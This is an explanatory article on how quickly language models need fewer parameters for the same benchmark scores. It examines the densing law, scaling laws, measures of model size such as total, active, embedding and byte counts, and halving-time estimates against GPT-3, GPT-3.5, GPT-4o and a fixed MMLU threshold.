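# How fast language models need fewer parameters for the same performance

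## What capability density is and which growth rates are claimed

A large language model is a program that continues text. People usually state its size as its number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. Since about 2023, developers have repeatedly released small models that score as well on standard tests as much larger models from a year or two earlier.

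*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines capability density as the size a model appears to have, judging by its test scores, divided by its actual size. A 4B model that scores like a 12B model from a fixed reference family has a density of 3. The paper also estimates that the highest density among open models doubles about every 3.3 months, which would mean that a given score needs about a twelfth of the parameters a year later. If that rate is right and lasts, laptops and phones could run much more capable models. Other estimates measure somewhat different things, which a single quoted number can obscure.

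### Parameters, tokens and benchmarks

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers made up mostly of large tables of numbers, called parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a standard transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, excluding the vocabulary table. Width is the length of the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which gives 12 × 48 × 1,600², or about 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion.

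A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan and colleagues used web text with 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. During pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. Pre-training produces a base model, which developers then usually tune to follow instructions or to reason at length.

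Users care less about loss than about whether the model gets things right. Loss also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is awkward for comparing models from different developers. Most comparisons therefore use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Xiao and colleagues used five: MMLU for knowledge-heavy questions in English, BBH for hard logical reasoning, MATH for mathematics problems, and HumanEval and MBPP for writing code.

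### Scaling laws

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the pattern as a power law, a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For models with plenty of training data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the parameter count and N_c a constant. The exponent is tiny. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of 5%. Their exponent for data is 0.095, so doubling the training text cuts the loss by about 6%.

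It helps to read the parameter formula backwards. If a developer finds some other way to cut the loss by 5%, say by cleaning the training text, that is worth as much as doubling the parameters. The developer could instead keep the old loss and halve the model. A 16% cut is worth a factor of ten. So a modest improvement in training can show up as a very large fall in parameter count, and a model that matches another at a tenth of the size is less astonishing than it sounds. (The exact percentages belong to this one fit, on models of up to 1.5B parameters.)

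Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and gave parameters and data a term each:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not completely predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. Because these two terms are added together, more data can make up for fewer parameters, but only up to a point, since no amount of data reduces A/N^α.

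Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters against data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large models of the day had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70B instead of 280B) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and also beat the 175B GPT-3.

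Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is roughly the best for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to overtrain a small model, meaning to train it on far more data than that ratio suggests. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which for the 8B version is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Some of the fall in parameter counts therefore comes from using more compute in training.

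### Why parameter count matters to a user

All of a model's parameters have to sit in working memory while it runs, so the memory it needs is its parameter count times the bits per parameter, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70B model takes 140 GB, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, reduces this to 35 GB at 4 bits. An 8B model at 4 bits takes 4 GB. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB, some of which is needed for intermediate results from processing the conversation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the practical limit for this card at about 40B parameters. Flagship phones in 2026 could run models of about 4B parameters.

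A model's size also limits its speed. The chip has to read the whole model from memory to produce each token, so tokens per second cannot exceed the memory's bandwidth divided by the size of the stored model. A phone that reads 77 GB per second can get at most 19 tokens per second from an 8B model at 4 bits. An H100, a data-centre chip, can get at most 838 from the same model and 96 from a 70B model at 4 bits.

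Real speeds are lower, and can be much lower on fast chips. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that with 7B and 8B models, the H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, compared with 81% for the much slower L4. Halving a model's size should therefore nearly double its speed on slow hardware, but will probably speed it up less on the fastest chips.

Kaplan and colleagues count about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) models most of this computation as proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens the model writes. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. In a mixture of experts, a common design for large models, they are only part of the total. If a new model has half as many active parameters but writes twice as many tokens to reach the same answers,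 it needs about as much arithmetic as before.

### The smallest model that reaches a score

Fix a benchmark and a score s. Let N(s, t) be the smallest parameter count of any model that reaches s and is available by date t. This number never rises, since a new release cannot undo an old one. It stays flat for a while and then drops when someone releases a smaller model that clears the bar. The halving time summarises how fast it drops:

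halving time = elapsed time / log2(old size / new size)

The base-2 logarithm counts the halvings between the two sizes. Suppose the smallest model to score 60% on some exam has 40B parameters, and 18 months later a 5B model also scores 60%. The ratio is 8, or three halvings, so the halving time is 6 months.

Xiao and colleagues report that MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released on 1 February 2024, did about as well as Mistral-7B, released on 27 September 2023. Mistral-7B has 2.9 times as many parameters and came out 127 days earlier, so the formula gives 2.7 months. But this is the halving time of N(s, t) only if each model was the smallest available at that score when it was released. If a 5B model had already matched Mistral-7B in September 2023, the answer would have been about 4 months. Choosing an older model that was larger than necessary always makes progress look faster.

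To convert a halving time of H months into a yearly factor, take 2^(12/H).

| Halving time | Fall in one year | Fall in two years | Size that matches a 70B model after one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3 months | about 12-fold | about 155-fold | 5.6B |
| 3.5 months | about 11-fold | about 116-fold | 6.5B |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 16-fold | 17.5B |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 35B |

Small differences in the halving time compound quickly. Between 3.3 and 3.5 months the two-year factors already differ by a third.

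Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, measured something close to N(s, t). He took over 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard, averaged their scores on six benchmarks, and tracked the size needed to reach a fixed average. For an average of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year, a halving time of 3.6 months. However, he used the 25th percentile of the sizes of passing models, while N(s, t) uses the smallest. This makes the estimate less sensitive to a single outlier but more dependent on which models people upload. If people uploaded many small models that passed, the 25th percentile would fall even if the smallest size stayed the same. The data are also older than the paper, since the leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI.

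### The growth rates people quote

A language model's capability density is its effective parameter size divided by its actual parameter size, where the effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. The best-known claim about its growth is the densing law, according to which the maximum density of open-weight base models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) grows exponentially. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.3 months from 29 models. According to Tsinghua University, in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the later journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, based on 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. Xiao and colleagues warn that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

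At a fixed score, the effective size is also fixed, so doubling the density means halving the parameters. But the densing law tracks the densest model at each date, whatever its score. In 2024 the densest models were small, such as Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, with densities of about 3. Llama-3.1-405B scored among the best open models that year but was not the densest. Tsinghua University describes the law as meaning that every 3.5 months, a model half the size can match the current state of the art. This assumes that gains among 4B and 9B models carry over to models with several hundred billion parameters. They may, but the trend in maximum density can't show whether they do.

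Epoch AI reports that the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card match the best score any model had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) rounds this lag to a year or less. In direct comparisons, models with 3B to 13B parameters matched GPT-3, and later GPT-3.5, on particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI reports a lag, which is the number of months until models small enough for a consumer graphics card match a frontier model's score. A lag differs from a halving time because it doesn't account for the frontier model's size. Suppose the card holds a 40B model and the lag is nine months. If the frontier model had 80B parameters, the number of parameters needed for that score halved once in nine months. If it had 1,280B, the number halved five times, or once every 1.8 months. The lag can also shrink without any progress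 in models when people buy better cards. Epoch AI raised its size limit from 28B to 40B when the RTX 5090 replaced the RTX 4090. Converting a lag into a halving time requires the sizes of the frontier models, and Epoch AI's table gives a parameter count for only one of them, the GPT-4 of June 2023.

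## Choosing how to count size and what counts as equal performance

The halving-time formula takes the sizes and dates of two models and assumes that they perform equally well. "Size" has at least four common meanings, and there are even more ways to define equal performance. The same pair of models can give a halving time of three months or six, depending on these choices.

### Total and active parameters

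In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token passes through nearly all the parameters. In a mixture of experts, each layer has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts stay in memory, unused until another token is routed to them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives enough detail to calculate how many parameters are active for each token. gpt-oss-20b has 20.9B parameters, of which 19.1B are in experts. Each layer has 32 experts and the router picks 4, so each token uses an eighth of the expert parameters, or 2.4B. The attention layers add 0.6B and the table that produces the output probabilities adds another 0.6B, for a total of 3.6B active parameters. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8B parameters, of which 5.1B are active, so it is 5.6 times the size of gpt-oss-20b by total parameters but only 1.4 times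 by active parameters.

Active parameters determine the computation per token, but memory use depends on total parameters. Gemma 4 26B A4B uses 3.8B of its 25.2B parameters for each token, but Google estimates that it needs 57.7 GB of memory at 16 bits. A dense 3.8B model would need about 9 GB. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that total parameter count is also a better predictor than active parameter count of how many facts a model can recall.

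Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) allows an unusually clean comparison because it covers dense and mixture-of-experts models of the same date, with the same training data and the same tests. The base versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B (30B total parameters, 3B active) and the dense Qwen3-14B perform about equally well. They score 81.4% and 81.1% on MMLU, and the mixture-of-experts model is ahead on 10 of 15 tests. It is about twice the size of the dense model by total parameters but about a fifth of the size by active parameters, so the choice of measure alone changes the size comparison by a factor of ten.

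The choice between total and active parameters matters for trends because designs are getting sparser. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, lists the largest open Qwen3 model at 235B total and 22B active, and its Qwen3.5 successor at 397B total and 17B active. The total rose by 69% while the active count fell by 23%, so the shift counts as progress only if size is measured in active parameters. Total parameters are the safer default for claims that models are getting smaller, with the active count reported alongside.

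### Embeddings and "effective" parameters

A model begins by looking up each token in an embedding table, which has one row per vocabulary entry. A lookup takes almost no arithmetic, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the table out of the parameter count, as Kaplan and colleagues did. The choice hardly matters in large models. The input and output tables together hold 1% of the parameters in gpt-oss-120b and 5.5% in gpt-oss-20b.

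It matters a lot for Gemma 4 E4B, Google's model for phones and laptops. The "E" stands for "effective", and the model card from Google DeepMind lists 4.5B effective parameters, or 8B with embeddings. The difference is so large because every layer has its own embedding table. Google estimates that the model needs 17.9 GB at 16 bits, including a 20% overhead. A model with 4.5B parameters in all would need about 11 GB. (Google's mobile build gets down to 2.5 GB, but it does so by storing parameters in fewer bits.)

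Gemma 3 27B scores 67.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the later Gemma 4 E4B scores 69.4%. Total parameters fell from 27B to 8B between the two, which is a 3.4-fold fall, or 1.8 halvings. Comparing the 27B total with E4B's effective count of 4.5B instead gives a sixfold fall, or 2.6 halvings, and makes the halving time look about a third shorter than it is.

A smaller problem with comparing parameter counts is that some models use one embedding table for both input and output. Raschka points out that Llama 3.2 3B does this and Nanbeige 4.1 3B does not. Sharing the table lowers the parameter count, though in his experience it nearly always makes the training loss worse.

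### Bytes in memory

Parameter counts don't reflect how many bits each parameter takes. PrismML took Qwen3.6-27B and restricted every weight to −1, 0 or +1. According to the model's download page, prism-ml's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, a choice among three values carries log2(3), or 1.585 bits, and each group of 128 weights shares a 16-bit scale factor, which adds 0.125 bits per weight. At the resulting 1.71 bits per weight, 27.3B weights would take 5.9 GB. Current software stores each weight in a 2-bit slot, so the file takes 7.2 GB, compared with 54 GB for the original at 16 bits.

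The compressed model averages 80.5% on PrismML's 15 tests, 4.6 points below the original's 85.1%. When size is counted in parameters, the compressed model is slightly worse, because it is the same size and scores lower. But it is 7.5 times smaller in bytes.

Advertised bit-widths are unreliable. PrismML found that a common "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B averages 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" build averages 2.8, so file size is a better measure. Memory use also grows with the length of the conversation. The ternary model peaks at 8.4 GB with 4,000 tokens of context and at 14.7 GB with 100,000.

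Bytes are the right measure for checking whether a model will run on a particular machine, but they are awkward for measuring trends. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 halves a model's size twice, but anyone can quantise the old model too. A comparison is fair only if both models are stored in the same way, or at least both get the best compression now available. The savings from quantisation are also limited, since at 1.71 bits per parameter there are few bits left to remove.

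The table gives three sizes for each of six models, with ranks from smallest to largest. The storage figures for gpt-oss-20b and Ternary Bonsai are for the released models, while the other storage figures assume exactly 4 bits per parameter. The active parameter count for E4B is Google's "effective" count.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B (1) | 4.5B (4) | 4.0 GB (1) |
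| Gemma 4 12B | 12B (2) | 12B (5) | 6.0 GB (2) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9B (3) | 3.6B (2) | 13.7 GB (5) |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2B (4) | 3.8B (3) | 12.6 GB (4) |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 27.3B (5) | 27.3B (6) | 7.2 GB (3) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B (6) | 3B (1) | 15.0 GB (6) |

Qwen3-30B-A3B has the most total parameters and the fewest active ones. Ternary Bonsai has the most active parameters but takes about half the storage of gpt-oss-20b.

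### One benchmark, an average or an index

A single benchmark score is easy to check and interpret, but the comparison depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b scores 98.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition with tools, and gpt-oss-120b, which is 5.6 times as large, scores 97.9%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller model scores 71.5% and the larger one 80.1%, both without tools. On the hard subset of OpenAI's health benchmark, they score 10.8% and 30.0%. Someone who looked only at AIME would conclude that the smaller model performs just as well.

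An average over several tests is less sensitive to one odd result, but it can hide a loss on a particular test. Ternary Bonsai keeps 95% of the original model's average score, but its score drops from 68.0% to 58.5% on a test of following instructions and from 79.9% to 69.0% on questions about images. Comparing averages also requires scores for both models on all the same tests, and old models often have no scores on new tests.

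An index combines many benchmarks into one number. Raschka cites one on which GLM-5, with 744B parameters, is slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5, with a trillion. An index measures more than any single test, but a point on it is hard to interpret, and scores stop being comparable if the publisher replaces some of the tests. For estimating a halving time, an average over a fixed list of tests is probably the best compromise, as long as the separate results appear with it.

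### Scores near chance and near the ceiling

Random guessing on four-option questions gets 25%. In Qwen Team's tests, the base versions of Gemma 3 with 1B, 4B and 27B parameters scored 24.8%, 24.2% and 26.3% on GPQA. On the 198-question Diamond subset, those scores would be 49, 48 and 52 right answers. The test was too hard for all three models, so their similar scores are not evidence that the 1B model performs as well as one 27 times its size. On MMLU, the 27B model scored 78.7%, while the 1B model was still near chance at 26.3%.

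One remedy is to rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

On a test with four options, adjusting for chance turns a score of 30% into 6.7% and a score of 40% into 20%, so the second model's adjusted score is three times the first's. The score expected from guessing differs between tests, and is near 10% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options.

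PrismML's measure of density, −log2(1 − score/100) divided by the size in gigabytes, leaves out this correction. It gives 0.40 for Ternary Bonsai at its ideal size and 0.05 for the original. A 0.1 GB program that guessed at random on four-option questions would get 4.15, about ten times the density of Ternary Bonsai.

When scores are near a benchmark's maximum, large differences in size produce tiny differences in score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen3-32B beats that of Qwen3-14B by only 0.9 points (93.4% to 92.5%), compared with 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro. If these gaps are typical, a one-point error in the score changes the implied size by a factor of about 2.5 on GSM8K and 1.2 on MMLU-Pro. The AIME result above is also affected, because the competition has 30 problems and a lead of 0.8 points is about a quarter of one problem.

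A benchmark's ceiling can also be lower than 100%. Raschka noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored almost the same on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, though users found the later model better. He suspects some of the remaining problems are unsolvable.

Li's test of 1,400 factual questions, sorted into seven tiers from well known to very obscure, shows both effects. Among open models, ten times as many parameters added about 7 points on the easiest tier, 30 on the fourth and 2 on the hardest, so nearly all the information about size comes from the middle tiers.

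### Test conditions

Testers usually put some solved examples in the prompt to show a base model what an answer should look like. Qwen Team used five examples for MMLU, four for GSM8K, three for BBH and none for one group of coding tests. With too few examples, a base model may give the right answer in a form that the grader marks wrong, so a score with five examples should not be compared with a score with none.

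Tuning can make a larger difference. The tuned version of Gemma 3 27B scores 67.6% on MMLU-Pro in Google DeepMind's table, while the base version scores 52.9% in Qwen Team's, though the different testers may account for some of the gap. Gemma 4 E2B, which has 5.1B parameters including embeddings, scores 60.0% after tuning, so it beats the base version of Gemma 3 27B but not the tuned one. Comparing the new tuned model with the old base model would therefore show a fivefold reduction in size that disappears when both are tuned.

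Performance also depends on reasoning effort. On AIME 2025 without tools, gpt-oss-20b scores 37.1% at low effort and 91.7% at high effort, compared with 80.0% for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort.

Results can also depend on who runs the test. PrismML reports that Bonsai 2 27B, a later ternary model, keeps 98.2% of the full model's average over 14 benchmarks. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested it on 47 messages that a program had to sort by three criteria. It got all three right for 12 messages, while a 4-bit version of the same original did so for 19. Bartlett says both results can be true, because PrismML let the model reason at length and he did not. With only 47 messages, the gap of seven could also be partly luck. But nearly all of the loss was on one criterion, whether a message refers back to something earlier, and 23 of the 29 errors there were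 the same mistake. That looks like a real weakness that an average over 14 benchmarks would not reveal.

### Closed models and the size of GPT-4o

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so any halving time that starts from such a model relies on a guess. In 2026, for example, the investor Tunguz wrote that the size needed to match GPT-4o's score on HumanEval had fallen from 1.8 trillion parameters to 4 billion (Gemma 4 E4B) in 23 months, "a 450x compression". That is 8.8 halvings, or one every 2.6 months.

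The 1.8 trillion figure appears to be the size of a different model, the original GPT-4. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), a newsletter issue for Epoch AI, gives that figure for GPT-4 and puts GPT-4o at around 200B. Starting from 200B makes the fall 50-fold and the halving time 4.1 months. Keeping the 1.8 trillion would mean measuring from GPT-4's release in March 2023, which gives a period of about 37 months and a halving time of 4.2 months.

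Erdil inferred GPT-4o's size from its speed and price. Serving many users at once spreads the cost of reading the active parameters from memory, but each user receives text more slowly. A given model and chip therefore have a lowest possible cost per token at each speed, and this cost is lower for smaller models. Erdil calculated it for GPT-4 and for scaled-down copies of GPT-4, running on NVIDIA H200 chips at $3 an hour. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, compared with at most about 55 tokens per second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. If the price includes some profit, the GPT-4o figures fit a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

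Erdil warns that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. It might be too low, because scaled-down copies of GPT-4 keep its ratio of total to active parameters, while speed depends mostly on the active ones. If GPT-4o is sparser than GPT-4, its total is larger than 200B. Price alone would be even weaker evidence. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found no simple relation between list price and total parameters among hosted open models, whose sizes are public, and models with similar active parameter counts could have different prices.

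Two newer methods estimate a model's size from what it has memorised. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models on his factual questions, and on that line ten times the parameters adds about 16 points. GPT-4o's score of 65.4% corresponds to roughly 390B parameters, with a 90% band of a factor of 3.2 either way, or about 120B to 1.2 trillion. The method will underestimate the size of models that often decline to answer.

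*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how often it correctly guesses the next word in famous texts such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 dense open models, and when he held each one out in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For GPT-4o, the fit gives 139B parameters, and a separate comparison with open models gives a lower bound of 111B. Only the lower bounds are reliable for mixture-of-experts models, since the fit gave 198B for one with a trillion parameters.

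The two methods can disagree widely. For GPT-4.1, Nikolić's fit gives 122B parameters and Li's gives 2.2 trillion, about 18 times as many. If GPT-4.1 is a mixture of experts, the first number may be far too low, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. For GPT-4o, the estimates are compatible with 200B, and Li's band ends below 1.8 trillion.

The count for Gemma 4 E4B matters here too. The table shows the halving time over 23 months for several sizes of GPT-4o.

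| Assumed size of GPT-4o | Halving time with E4B as 4B | Halving time with E4B as 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,800B (GPT-4's size) | 2.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 400B (Erdil's estimate doubled, close to Li's) | 3.5 months | 4.1 months |
| 200B (Erdil's estimate) | 4.1 months | 5.0 months |
| 111B (Nikolić's lower bound) | 4.8 months | 6.1 months |

GPT-4o's size is a total parameter count, so the 8B column is the consistent comparison, and 4 to 6 months is a fairer summary than 2.6. That range reflects only the uncertainty about size, not about whether the two models perform equally, which is assumed from one coding benchmark.

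### A checklist

- Write down total parameters, active parameters, whether embeddings are in the count, and the file size. Use the same measure for both models.
- Choose the tests before looking for a match, and show each result as well as the average.
- Drop any test on which either model is close to chance, or on which models of very different sizes score about the same.
- Compare base with base or tuned with tuned, with the same number of examples, the same reasoning effort and preferably the same tester.
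- For a closed model, work out the halving time for a low and a high size, or leave the model out.
- Check that each size and release date belong to the same model.

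## Comparing small models with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and fixed scores

The most familiar evidence that models need fewer parameters comes from comparing small new models with famous older ones they match, usually GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, or GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT in November 2022. A more systematic method is to fix a score, such as 60% on MMLU, and track the size of the smallest model that reaches it over time. Depending on the pair of models or the score, the number of parameters needed halves every two to nine months or so.

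### GPT-3

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced MMLU, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% with up to five solved examples in the prompt. That is a low score to beat, since guessing gets 25%. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored no more than 26.0%.

Meta's LLaMA-13B passed GPT-3 in February 2023 with a score of 46.9% (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported 45.3% for a 7B model that July, and *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reported 60.1% for another, which Mistral AI had released in September. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model, scored 47.5%, according to a list of base models in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Each halving time in the table is measured from GPT-3's 175B parameters in May 2020.

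| Model | Released | MMLU | Fall in size since GPT-3 | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 46.9% | 13-fold | 8.8 months |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 45.3% | 25-fold | 8.1 months |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 60.1% | 25-fold | 8.6 months |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | September 2024 | 47.5% | 350-fold | 6.1 months |

Mistral 7B scores 15 points higher than Llama 2 7B, but comparing it with GPT-3 gives a longer halving time, because it came out two months later and the calculation gives no credit for the extra points. It therefore belongs in a series with a higher score threshold than GPT-3's.

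LLaMA-13B also beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests with scores for both models, including BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test (78.1% to 60.5%). It lost narrowly on PIQA, which covers everyday physics (80.1% to 81.0%), and on OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science (56.4% to 57.6%). It also scored lower on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects (35.8% to 36.7%). The GPT-3 scores come from earlier papers, so gaps of about a point may only reflect differences in testing.

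Llama 2 7B is a less convincing match for GPT-3. Its average on common-sense tests was 63.9%, compared with 66.1% for LLaMA-13B. Since LLaMA-13B was only slightly ahead of GPT-3 on such tests, Llama 2 7B was probably slightly behind. Mistral 7B beat GPT-3 on all five common-sense tests for which both papers give scores. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, Mistral 7B scored 28.8% with five examples in its prompt, and GPT-3 scored 29.9% with 64. Going from five examples to 64 raised LLaMA-13B's score by 3.8 points, so Mistral 7B would probably have scored higher than GPT-3 with the same number of examples.

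A halving time of eight or nine months is much slower than the densing law's 3.3 to 3.5 months. At 3.5 months per halving, the size would have fallen to about 0.25B in the 33 months between GPT-3 and LLaMA-13B. But the densing law covers models released since February 2023, so the two results are consistent. From LLaMA-13B to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the size fell 26-fold in under 19 months, a halving every 4.0 months. The slower decline came before LLaMA-13B, and much of that period predates Chinchilla, when developers were building models too large for their training data.

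LLaMA-13B may also not have been the first small model to match GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues list an MMLU score of 55.1% for Flan-T5-XXL, an 11B model that Google tuned to follow instructions in 2022. It was smaller and earlier than LLaMA-13B and scored higher. Comparing Flan-T5-XXL with GPT-3 gives a halving time of about seven months, although this compares a tuned model with a base model.

### GPT-3.5

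Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) says that Phi-3-mini, a 3.8B model from April 2024, rivals GPT-3.5. Microsoft ran Phi-3-mini and a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 through the same tests with the same prompts, and both are tuned models, so the comparison is fairer than those with GPT-3.

| Test | Phi-3-mini | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.0% | 85.8% |
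| AGIEval (exams written for people) | 37.5% | 48.4% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 53.8% | 63.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 70.0% | 77.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| BBH (logical reasoning) | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Average of 20 tests | 69.7% | 72.8% |

Phi-3-mini scored lower than GPT-3.5 on 15 of the 20 tests in the average, though one of the 15, TruthfulQA, is uncertain. The table lists GPT-3.5 at 85.8% on that test, the same figure as on TriviaQA, but the printed average implies about 66%, close to Phi-3-mini's 65.0%. Phi-3-mini was slightly ahead on a chat benchmark and GPQA, which Microsoft left out of the average.

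The largest reliable gap by far is on TriviaQA, partly because Microsoft filtered the training text to leave out facts that would take up room in a small model, such as the result of a particular football match, and kept more text that might help with reasoning. Phi-3-small, with 7B parameters, did even worse on TriviaQA (58.1%) but beat GPT-3.5 on MMLU (75.7%) and on average (73.6%). The 3.8B model came close to GPT-3.5, so the number of parameters needed almost halves if coming close counts as the same performance.

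Neither gives a good halving time, because OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's size. With November 2022 as the start date, Phi-3-mini gives a halving time of 3.0 months if GPT-3.5 has 175B parameters, like GPT-3, and 7.0 months if it has 20B. If the start date is instead November 2023, when OpenAI released the version that Microsoft tested, the halving times are 1.0 and 2.3 months.

A model of known size with a similar score makes a better comparison than GPT-3.5. Touvron and colleagues tuned LLaMA-65B to follow instructions, which raised its MMLU score to 68.9%, almost exactly Phi-3-mini's. Their paper came out 14 months before Phi-3-mini, and their model has 17 times as many parameters. These two tuned models give a halving time of 3.4 months, although different teams tested them.

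Sources disagree about GPT-3.5's own score, and the date when a 3B model first beat it depends on which score is used. The Llama 2 paper quotes 70.0% from OpenAI and Microsoft measured 71.4%, but Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, uses 64.8%. In the list of base models that includes Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 3B model passed 64.8% in September 2024 (Qwen2.5-3B, with 65.6%). The first 3B model in the list to pass 70.0% came 15 months later, in December 2025 (Ministral-3-3B, with 70.7%), and none passes 71.4%.

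### The smallest model above 60% on MMLU

Using a fixed score avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on one closed model. The best-known example is also from Stanford HAI, which reports that the smallest model scoring above 60% on MMLU was PaLM in 2022, with 540B parameters, and Phi-3-mini in 2024, with 3.8B. The parameter count fell 142-fold, or 7.2 halvings, in just under 25 months, so the halving time is 3.4 months. This result looks like independent support for the densing law.

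However, DeepMind had published a smaller such model, Chinchilla, about a week before PaLM in 2022. Chinchilla had 70B parameters and scored 67.5%. Starting from Chinchilla, the parameter count fell 18-fold, with a halving time of 5.9 months. Google also had a 62B version of PaLM that reached 62.8% after longer training.

| First model | Last model | Fall in size | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
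| PaLM 540B, April 2022 | Phi-3-mini, April 2024 | 142-fold | 3.4 months |
| Chinchilla 70B, March 2022 | Phi-3-mini, April 2024 | 18-fold | 5.9 months |
| Gopher 280B, December 2021 | Phi-3-mini, April 2024 | 74-fold | 4.6 months |
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | Phi-3-mini, April 2024 | 17-fold | 3.4 months |
| Chinchilla 70B, March 2022 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, September 2024 | 47-fold | 5.4 months |
| LLaMA-65B, February 2023 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, September 2024 | 43-fold | 3.5 months |

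Gopher, DeepMind's predecessor to Chinchilla, scored exactly 60.0%, so it counts if the rule is "at least 60%" but not if it is "above 60%". Mistral 7B scored 60.1% and counts either way.

The rows that begin with LLaMA-65B are for someone who wants a model they can download, which rules out PaLM, Chinchilla and Gopher. They give 3.4 and 3.5 months, as fast as the Stanford figure, but only because they leave out the year between Chinchilla and LLaMA-65B. In that year, the smallest size for 60% fell only from 70B to 65B, or to 62B with the longer-trained PaLM, before falling quickly afterward. Llama 2 34B, one step in Stanford HAI's chart, is a doubtful entry in a comparison of downloadable models, because Meta published its scores but held the model back for further safety testing.

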